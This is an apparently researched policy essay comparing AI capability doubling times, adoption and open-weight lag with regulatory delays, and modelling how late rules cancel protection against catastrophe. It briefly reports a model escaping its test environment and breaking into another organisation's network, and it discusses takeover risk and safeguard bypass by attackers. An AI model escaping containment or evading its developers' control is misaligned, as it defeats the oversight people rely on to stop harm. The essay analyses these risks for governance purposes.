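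Small statistical choices also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. By May, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) responded by adding much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, which is some evidence that the earlier acceleration did not come only from running out of hard tasks.

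The same update included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

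One likely reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where people may not know for months whether the choice was good.

### Ten times longer is not always the same step

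METR's curve assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results on it, and let the difficulty added by each doubling vary to fit the data.

Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take humans over most of the range, but it was almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult than a three-minute one. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

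Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, their points were almost identical to METR's. The straight-line assumption had smoothed over the flat stretch, so METR's chart may show progress on these tasks well, but with some of the minutes mislabelled.

Their warning about longer tasks is more important. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the 30 hours or so that the old task set covered. If difficulty barely rises between, say, one week and one month of human work, a modest improvement in AI could raise the measured time horizon fourfold. If it rises steeply over some range, the measured horizon could barely move even while AI is improving.

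The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In 2025 METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a particular date. A later analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four plausible curves fitted the January 2026 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A doubling time therefore summarises past growth reasonably well, but using it to forecast means assuming that the pace will hold. That assumption is harder to defend if AI is already speeding up AI research, a possibility that METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

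### Can capability double?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has meaningful units, and that claims about how fast capability grows therefore have no clear meaning.

Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires an interval scale, on which a step of one unit always represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3. Measuring a doubling requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree.

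Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 320 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 720. If capability is proportional to minutes, Lewis notes, that step was a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. If capability instead goes up by the same amount with each doubling, the step was a little over one doubling, compared with about six and a half between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. METR's data are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

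Other measures have similar problems. A benchmark score, meaning the percentage of questions a model gets right on a standard test, can double from 40% to 80% but can't double again. A model that doubles its score also isn't necessarily twice as good at anything outside the test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks. It uses a method that also underlies modern IQ tests, with the formula

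score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is a logistic curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. A model can then get a place on the index without taking every test.

The ECI has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary. Epoch once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, at 150. The index can give a rate in points per year, but even that depends on the assumption that the same curve fits every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

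The ECI can still help show whether progress has changed pace. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several metrics and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted those subjects, and computers can check the answers. Epoch AI did not find acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, though it had too little early data there to be confident. Lewis suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizons may reflect a shared distortion, because people design benchmarks to tell current models apart.

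Chess-style ratings come closer to having real units. In one version, a player with twice the strength has twice the odds of beating any opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. AI models can have such ratings too, so their strength can have a doubling time, but it applies only to the odds of winning. As Lewis points out, a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

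Lewis is right that nobody should say AI capability doubles every few months. His objection is weaker against the narrower claim that METR's data support, which concerns the length of tasks that models succeed at half the time. That length is measured in human working time, which has a true zero. A ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one, so task length can double even if "capability" can't. Judging how much more dangerous or useful the models have become requires other evidence.

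### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, of the sixteen signs of "messiness" METR rated, the average task had 3.2 and none had more than eight. The instructions are clear, a program can score the result, and the work needs little outside context. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

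In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this makes the charts badly misleading. He compared time horizons from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the same models' time horizons were 33 times as long on benchmarks as on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as on real work at Google. For the best models in September 2026, he gives a benchmark time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times the estimate for Google, which is about nine minutes.

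The benchmark time horizons in this comparison are less reliable than they look because METR did not measure them. They were converted from ECI scores using a formula that can produce large errors when extended to newer models. Still, a 33-fold gap is probably too large to be explained by conversion error, and it fits with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

The choice of 80% also makes a big difference. Naam's data for OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

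As a rough calculation, logistic curves drawn through the middle of the two bands give a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours and 15 minutes in October, which is a doubling time of about five months. On the same curves, the 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

The exact numbers deserve little weight, because two points are very few for fitting a curve and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest band. They do suggest how both sides could be partly right. Agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks that they sometimes complete, while the length of task that they complete reliably grew slowly. Naam also finds slow growth at 80% success between June and October. The 80% figure, or a stricter one, is more relevant to deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, while the 50% figure is more relevant to worries about a model that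 needs to succeed only once.

Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single time horizon therefore covers very different levels of ability, even within one company's research.

### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the time horizon

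Errors in time horizons do not necessarily cause an error in the doubling time. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's time horizon would also be twice as long as it should be. On a logarithmic scale, the whole line would move up but its slope would not change, so the doubling time would stay the same.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although people take different amounts of time, some attempts fail, and some times are guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger who uses the name ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis under different assumptions about these uncertainties. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

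The time horizons themselves moved much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore unwise to treat a particular value, such as eight hours, as a special threshold.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one possibility he could not test, that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If so, their times would be shorter than a typical professional's, and the newest models' time horizons would be underestimated relative to those of older models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate.

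The check is a good response to the complaint that METR measured human times carelessly, but it doesn't address Naam's argument, because it uses METR's tasks throughout. If time horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, both would have the same doubling time, and real work would trail by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. The OpenAI figures at 50% success also suggest this, though less dramatically. With doubling times of 3.6 months on benchmarks and five months on real work, the gap would double in about a year.

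### Which doubling times to use

For well-defined software tasks at 50% success, METR's estimates of the doubling time fall between three and seven months. The most recent, 3.6 months, is the best single figure for 2026. The seven-month estimate covers the whole period since 2019 and would fit the future only if progress slowed. The three-month estimate reflects the rapid growth since 2024 and is based on the fewest models. The rough figure of five months for research work at OpenAI is within the same range, but it comes from one company and only two points in time.

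Projected growth depends heavily on which doubling time in that range is used. Over the 17 months that an EU law takes on average at first reading, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about five if it doubled every seven months, 26 if every 3.6 months, and 50 if every three months.

These figures cover only some abilities, so none of them measures the speed of AI progress as a whole. METR found exponential trends in several other fields, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian note that in video understanding, METR found that the time a task takes a person poorly predicted whether AI could do it, so a time horizon in that field is not very informative. METR's staff have not yet found a single case of AI designing a useful test of AI systems, so they have no starting point for measuring a trend in that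 ability.

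## Should regulation be compared with the growth of capability, of use or of harm?

Doubling times for task length measure how quickly AI models improve in tests, but governments make rules to prevent harm. If a technology causes harm only after many people and companies use it, lawmakers have until then to make rules, and the technology could take decades to spread that widely.

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, even if the models improve very quickly. They call those technologies normal too, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

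The argument works well for harm to workers. It works badly for deliberate misuse, and worse for AI systems that escape their developers' control.

### Why harm might follow use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and whole industries slowly reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limits. Their other main premise is that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from deployment, not development. If both premises hold, lawmakers can learn little about the timing of harm from how fast AI methods improve.

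Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference, give an example of each stage: large language models as method, an AI code editor as product, individuals creating simple apps as early adoption, and extreme personalisation as later adaptation. METR's time horizon measures only the first stage.

The essay's main historical evidence is electricity. Its benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

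Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

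Regulation itself causes some of this slowness. The essay lists US supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act among the limits on diffusion. It would therefore be a mistake to count on slow diffusion where no such rules exist yet.

### How fast AI is spreading

A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after ChatGPT gained slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

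Later figures are higher. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts AI use among individuals in the United States at 62% in May 2026. The share is lower among firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses US Census Bureau data, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

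*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau's measure of AI use by firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the bureau changed its method. At that rate, it doubles in about 16 months. The Census data also show that adoption was expected to rise from 18% to 22% within six months, which implies a doubling time of about 21 months. Firms' use of AI therefore takes four to six times as long to double as METR's latest time horizons.

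Some researchers dispute that adoption is slow. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that AI companies have gained users, that each user probably uses AI more intensely, and that revenue has grown faster than Google's or Uber's did. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users and say that AI has spread faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison is unfair because computers were expensive and chatbots are not. Revenue is harder for them to dismiss, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But that revenue may come largely from a few heavy users, so it is weak evidence that most workplaces have changed.

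Economic effects seem to lag even further behind. *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026), a blog summary of a survey in four countries, reports that over 80% of firms saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years. About 70% of the surveyed firms used AI, nearly four times the Census figure. Measured adoption depends heavily on which firms are surveyed and what they are asked, so growth within a single survey is a better guide to how fast adoption is rising.

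To judge whether regulation is keeping up with harm to workers, it should be compared with the growth of use by firms. A model that can do an accountant's work does not replace any accountants until firms use it for that. The best current figure for this growth is the doubling time of 16 to 21 months, although it counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has automated a whole department.

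### Robots spread slowly, but governments may still fall behind

Governments will probably have more time to regulate robots than chatbots, because robots take longer to adopt. Liu notes in his paper on embodied AI that a firm has to buy the machines, have them certified as safe, fit them into its site, maintain them and redesign the work around them.

He argues that governments can still fall behind, partly because they are looking at the wrong statistics. In a warehouse, robots may take over moving the goods while people still pick and pack them. Employment figures then show no change, although workers' hours or pay may already be falling. Manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure also leaves out which tasks the robots do and whether they run on general AI models. After the robots are installed, a software update could improve many of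 them at once.

Liu proposes ways to measure three kinds of lag:

| Lag | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Observational | How often firms report on their robots, how late the reports are, and what share of deployments they cover |
| Institutional | Time from a verified signal to a regulatory review, retraining programme or competition case |
| Distributive | Time from measurable effects on pay, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support |

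For Liu, the institutional lag ends only with a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty, a formal review or funded help, and not with a public statement or an early consultation. The share of deployments a government sees matters as much as how quickly it responds, because it could respond quickly to the few it sees and miss the rest.

He also sketches a trigger for warehouses. Officials would start a review if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. He says these thresholds are only illustrations and that firms might game the indicators. There is also little data yet on how widely firms use robots with general AI models, so the paper describes a plausible future problem more than a measured one. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that slow adoption gives lawmakers extra time, because they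 may not know about the adoption in its first years.

### Misuse depends on when weaker actors catch up

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) restates the normal technology view and makes clear that its argument from slow diffusion is about jobs. It concedes that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A small group can do serious damage with a tool that almost nobody else uses.

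A better comparison for misuse is the time weaker actors take to gain a capability that only the leading companies have at first. A rough measure of this is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to reach the same capability. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open-weight model became available with the date of the first public closed model that had an equal score on a broad index. The best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 64 days behind when it came out. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind. Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi on 3 December, but that includes the month after its release. For misuse, the lag at release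 matters more, because attackers can get the model from that day.

Other estimates are somewhat longer:

- **General ability:** Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index in the first months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from METR's data.
- **Cyberattacks:** The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it near the top of that range.
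- **Private tests:** *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because some developers train towards well-known benchmarks. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, the gap would shrink. But METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the leading models is 3.6 months, so it is too early to assume that open models are catching up.

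For cyberattacks, the best current estimate of the delay is six to seven months, because it comes from a test of the relevant skills and is more recent than the institute's range. The delay could be longer, because companies may have had the same ability in private models before releasing any. It could also be close to zero if attackers can get past the safeguards on a closed model. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

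Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions keep a capability away from attackers for a few months at most. They conclude that defence is more urgent than restrictions, and that governments should give priority to protecting the hospitals, schools, power grids and small agencies that attackers will target.

Strengthening defences is sensible, but defenders have to go through slow stages of adoption that attackers skip. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how an open-weight model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. So although slow diffusion protects an accountant whose employer has not yet started using AI, it also harms a hospital that is late to update its software.

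### Loss of control can begin before release

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Developers run their models before releasing them, to test them and to help with their own research. A dangerous model could therefore cause harm while it has no public users.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, reports that a model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's live network.

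Defenders of the normal technology view could answer that running a model inside a company is a kind of deployment, so harm still follows use. The premise would then hold, but regulators would lose the extra time, because the first use may come within days of training. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a different argument for safety, that companies can keep AI under control through monitoring, audits and limits on what each system may access. That argument depends on how well the controls work, not on how quickly AI is adopted. In a note to their guide, they also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

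Regulation should be compared with the growth in capability of the most advanced models inside AI companies. The closest public figure is METR's 3.6-month doubling time for models' time horizons, which has two large gaps. It does not show how far ahead unreleased models are, and a longer time horizon does not mean that a model will try to escape or that its developer will fail to stop it.

### Counting harm directly

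Measuring harm directly seems to avoid these difficulties. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That was 56% more than in 2023, a rate at which the annual count would double in about 19 months.

The count of reported AI incidents has grown about as much as firms' use of AI, so each use may have been no more dangerous than before. The count also depends heavily on what people notice and report. A fake video of a politician gets into the news within hours, while a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may never find out. One entry can describe a single victim or thousands. The count may fall while harm rises if journalists lose interest, and it will jump if a new law makes companies report incidents, even if nothing else changes. Bengio and colleagues note that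 harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

Security data have a similar problem. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a surge in disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But disclosures don't measure attacks, and a surge in them probably means that defenders are searching harder. Lambert also warns against reading much into cryptocurrency thefts, which were common long before these AI models.

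The record of past harm is even less useful for catastrophes. The number of catastrophes stays at zero until the first one happens, so it cannot show whether a rule will arrive in time.

### The same 17 months on three clocks

Suppose a company releases a closed model that can run a firm's payroll and also find serious security flaws in software. On the same day, the European Commission proposes a law covering both abilities. The law takes 17 months to pass, the average for EU laws adopted at first reading, and for simplicity its duties apply as soon as it passes. At the start, 1% of firms use the model for payroll.

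| Danger | Clock that matters | Best current figure | Position after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost payroll jobs | Use by firms | Doubles in about 16 months | About 2% of firms use it for payroll |
| Cyberattacks | Time until open-weight models catch up | 6 to 7 months | Anyone has been able to download an equally capable model for 10 or 11 months |
| Loss of control | Capability inside developers | Time horizon doubles in about 3.6 months | The model was running before the proposal, and the leading models' time horizon has since grown about 26-fold |

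The lag does almost no harm to payroll workers if the new use spreads as slowly as AI use in general, because only 2% of firms will have made the change when the law begins to apply. If the new use doubled every four months instead, it would reach 19% of firms by then, and many workers would lose their jobs before the law could help them.

For cyberattacks, the same lag is too long. A rule that makes companies put safeguards on closed models would do little against attackers who had downloaded an open-weight model ten months earlier. The calculation is also different, because the time until weaker actors catch up is a fixed delay rather than a doubling time, so it is subtracted from the lag. To have the law in force when the first equally capable open-weight model appeared, the Commission would have had to propose it 10 or 11 months before the closed model came out.

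## How much protection does a given lag cancel when AI progress is steady?

Nobody has measured the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe, so calculations about late responses are only illustrative. They can still show which unknown quantities matter most.

One example lag is 17 months, the average for an EU law agreed at first reading. The other is 48 months, roughly the average for the significant US rules that GAO traced in 2009. Neither includes the extra time that companies often get before they must comply. The main doubling times are 7 and 3.6 months, METR's original and latest estimates of how long task length takes to double, with a slower 12 months for comparison. "Steady" means that each doubling time stays constant.

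### A danger point some doublings away

Suppose a warning appears when AI is still m doublings of capability away from being able to cause a catastrophe. If capability doubles every T months, the danger point arrives after m × T months. A response that starts at the warning and takes L months is in time only if

L < m × T

If the danger is five doublings away, a government has 35 months when the doubling time T is 7 months, and 18 months when T is 3.6 months. A law that takes 17 months would be in time in both cases, though with only a month to spare in the second. A rule that takes 48 months would be too late in both.

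In practice nobody knows m. A crude assumption is that every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The response is late whenever m is less than L/T, so the chance of being late is L/T divided by 10, up to 100%. For example, a 17-month lag with a 7-month doubling time gives an L/T of about 2.4, and so a 24% chance of being late.

| Lag | T = 12 months | T = 7 months | T = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
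| 17 months | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 48 months | 40% | 69% | 100% |

Each month that a government cuts from a 17-month lag lowers the chance of being late by 1.4 percentage points if the doubling time is 7 months, and by 2.8 points if it is 3.6 months. With a 48-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, cutting the first 12 months doesn't help. Ten doublings take only 36 months, so the response is certain to be late unless the lag is shorter than that.

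These figures depend heavily on the range for m. If m ranged from 0 to 20, the 24% would fall to 12% and the 100% to 67%.

m could also be negative, because the warning may come after the danger point. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of how well tests reveal what AI systems can do, includes a lag between a system crossing a danger threshold and testers noticing. In one of its scenarios, new systems seem safe but there has been little testing, so the lag may be large. If m is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 10, a 17-month response is late in 37% of cases at T = 7 and in 56% at T = 3.6. In the sixth of cases where m is negative, even an instant response would be late.

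The economist Li Gan gives a more detailed model of this kind in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). He studies a pause agreed between two rival countries, and asks how long one of them has to react if the other secretly resumes development. In his example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it broke it after 24 months, because both countries have kept adding computing power. A nine-month response would therefore be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow two years later, even though neither country's AI had improved.

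In the threshold model, a response one day late is no better than one ten years late, and there is no danger before the threshold. Real risk probably builds more gradually, and a late response may still prevent much of it.

### A chance of catastrophe every month

The alternative is to give every month some chance of catastrophe. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the sum of the monthly hazard rates through month t.

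Cumulative hazard, H(t), is higher than the probability of a catastrophe by month t. To get through a year safely, the world has to get through every short stretch of it, so the chances of surviving each stretch multiply. Multiplying many numbers slightly below 1 gives an exponential, so the chance of reaching month t without a catastrophe is exp(−H(t)). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which twelve months at 1% each add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, but the chance of catastrophe is about 11%.

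The protective value of a response is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe within a stated period, compared with no response. Let the period end at month D, and suppose for now that the response removes all danger as soon as it takes effect.

Without any response, the chance of reaching month D safely is exp(−H(D)). An immediate response raises that chance to 1, so its protective value is 1 − exp(−H(D)). If the response arrives at month L, the world has to survive until then without help, and afterwards it is safe. The chance of reaching D is then exp(−H(L)), so the late response has a protective value of exp(−H(L)) − exp(−H(D)). Dividing this by the value of an immediate response gives

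share kept = [exp(−H(L)) − exp(−H(D))] / [1 − exp(−H(D))]

The rest is the cancelled share, the fraction of an immediate response's protective value that is lost because the response comes late:

cancelled share = [1 − exp(−H(L))] / [1 − exp(−H(D))]

The top of this fraction is the chance of a catastrophe before the response arrives, and the bottom is the chance of one during the whole period if nobody responds. So the cancelled share is the proportion of preventable catastrophes that happen before the response arrives.

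If the hazard is a constant 1% a month, about 451 out of 1,000 possible futures without a response contain a catastrophe within five years (60 months). In 156 of these, the catastrophe happens before month 17, so a 17-month lag cancels 156/451, or about 35%, of the response's protective value. In 381, it happens before month 48, so a 48-month lag cancels about 84%.

The 17-month lag takes up 28% of the period but cancels 35% of the response's value, because a catastrophe can happen only once. By the later months, it has already happened in some possible futures, so the response has fewer catastrophes left to prevent.

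### A hazard that doubles with capability

A constant hazard is a poor description of AI if more capable systems are more dangerous. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a month and doubles whenever capability doubles. The cumulative hazard by month t is then

H(t) = 0.001 × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With the same five-year period, the results are:

| Hazard rate | Catastrophe within 60 months, no response | Catastrophe before month 17 | Catastrophe before month 48 | Cancelled by 17-month lag | Cancelled by 48-month lag |
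|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a month | 45% | 16% | 38% | 35% | 84% |
| 0.1%, doubling every 12 months | 42% | 2.8% | 23% | 7% | 55% |
| 0.1%, doubling every 7 months | 98% | 4.3% | 69% | 4% | 70% |
| 0.1%, doubling every 3.6 months | Almost 100% | 12% | Almost 100% | 12% | Almost 100% |

With a 48-month lag, the share of protection cancelled rises as growth gets faster, from 55% to 70% to nearly all of it. In the fastest case, half of all futures contain a catastrophe by about month 25, so a rule that arrives in month 48 provides almost no protection.

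The share of protection that a 17-month lag cancels first falls from 7% to 4% as the doubling time shortens from 12 months to 7, then rises to 12% as it shortens further. Faster growth adds danger both before and after the response arrives, and the cancelled share depends on which of the two increases more.

As T falls from 12 to 7, the chance of a catastrophe before month 17 rises by about half, from 2.8% to 4.3%, while the chance over the whole five years more than doubles, from 42% to 98%. Most of the added catastrophes come after month 17, when the response is in force and can prevent them, so the cancelled share falls. As T falls from 7 to 3.6, the five-year chance can hardly rise because it is already near 100%, but the chance before month 17 nearly triples, so the cancelled share rises.

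A lag can cancel a smaller share of the protective value and still leave a higher chance of catastrophe before the response. The 17-month lag cancels 4% of the protective value at T = 7 and leaves a 4.3% chance of catastrophe before the response, while at T = 12 it cancels 7% and leaves a 2.8% chance.

Cutting a month from the lag helps much more when the lag is long, unlike in the threshold model. With a doubling time of 7 months, cutting the lag from 17 months to 16 lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.5 percentage points. Cutting it from 48 months to 47 lowers it by about 3.7 points, because the hazard has had much longer to grow.

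### Does faster growth bring more danger or only later danger?

The last two rows of the table assume that a catastrophe within five years is almost certain if nobody responds, which few people believe. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the example of a 75% chance of AI takeover while AI improves at full speed from automating programming to outperforming top experts. Gan cites lower figures, including 25% by 2100 from a team of forecasters and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

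A different calculation holds the five-year chance of catastrophe at 10% and varies how steeply the hazard rises, so a hazard that rises faster has to start lower.

| Hazard rate, with a 10% chance of catastrophe over 60 months | Cancelled by 17-month lag | Cancelled by 48-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 29% | 81% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 6% | 50% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 1% | 31% |
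| Doubles every 3.6 months | Less than 0.1% | 10% |

The faster the hazard grows, the less protection a given lag cancels, because more of the danger comes at the end of the period. If the hazard doubles every 3.6 months, about 90% of it falls in the final year.

The two tables give different answers about whether fast AI progress makes slow regulation more harmful, because they start from different assumptions. The first starts from a known hazard today, so faster growth raises the total risk. It suits someone who believes that AI is slightly dangerous now and that the danger doubles every few months. The second starts from a known total risk, such as 10% by a certain date, so faster growth only moves the danger later. It suits someone who already has an estimate of the overall risk.

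Neither starting point is well supported, but the second table is easy to misread as reassuring. In its fastest case, the hazard has to start at about one in five million a month. The end of the period is also fixed in advance at month 60, and a hazard rising that steeply would be very high soon afterward.

### How much the other assumptions matter

#### Hazard may not follow task length

The hazard could grow faster or slower than task length. Suppose task length doubles every 3.6 months and the hazard starts at 0.1% a month, as in the first table. If the hazard grows with the square root of task length, it doubles every 7.2 months and a 17-month lag cancels about 4% of the protection. If it grows in proportion to task length, the lag cancels 12%. If it grows with the square, it doubles every 1.8 months and the lag cancels 84%. This uncertainty affects the result more than the full range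 of estimates for METR's doubling time does.

Safety research can also slow the growth of the hazard. In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He chose this figure to fit the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measuring it. If it were right, this research would lengthen the hazard's doubling time from 7 months to about 54 months, or from 3.6 months to 6.5 months.

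The starting hazard is just as uncertain. A tenfold error in it equals about 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at a doubling time of T = 3.6 months. If today's hazard were 1% a month instead of 0.1%, a 17-month lag at that doubling time would cancel 73% instead of 12%. If it were 0.01%, the lag would cancel about 1%.

#### The response may be partial

Real rules don't remove all danger. If a response halves a constant hazard of 1% a month and takes effect immediately, it lowers the chance of harm over five years by 19 percentage points, compared with 45 for a fully effective response. A 17-month lag cancels nearly the same share of the protection in both cases, 31% for the partial response and 35% for the fully effective one.

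Partial responses do much worse when the hazard is growing. Halving a hazard that doubles every 3.6 months returns it to its level 3.6 months earlier, and it then keeps doubling. At T = 7, an immediate response that halves the hazard lowers the five-year chance of catastrophe by only 13 percentage points, while a fully effective response that arrives 17 months late lowers it by 94. A weak rule can therefore be much worse than a late one, which counts against rushing a rule if that makes it much less effective.

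Most published estimates of what AI policies could achieve are for partial responses. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could cap each company's risk, as judged by independent assessors, and guesses that this might reduce the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%. That would cut cumulative hazard by about 63%.

A rule's effect also depends on who has to follow it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build more capable AI. If a common rule limits the computing power all three use to make AI more capable, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If the rule instead requires all three to use a quarter of their computing power for safety research but lets them keep racing, the chance falls only to 54%. When just one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit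 is lost.

#### The period is a choice

The choice of five years is arbitrary. With a constant hazard of 1% a month, a 17-month lag cancels 73% of the protection over two years, 35% over five and 22% over ten, because the same early losses make up a smaller share of the total over a longer period.

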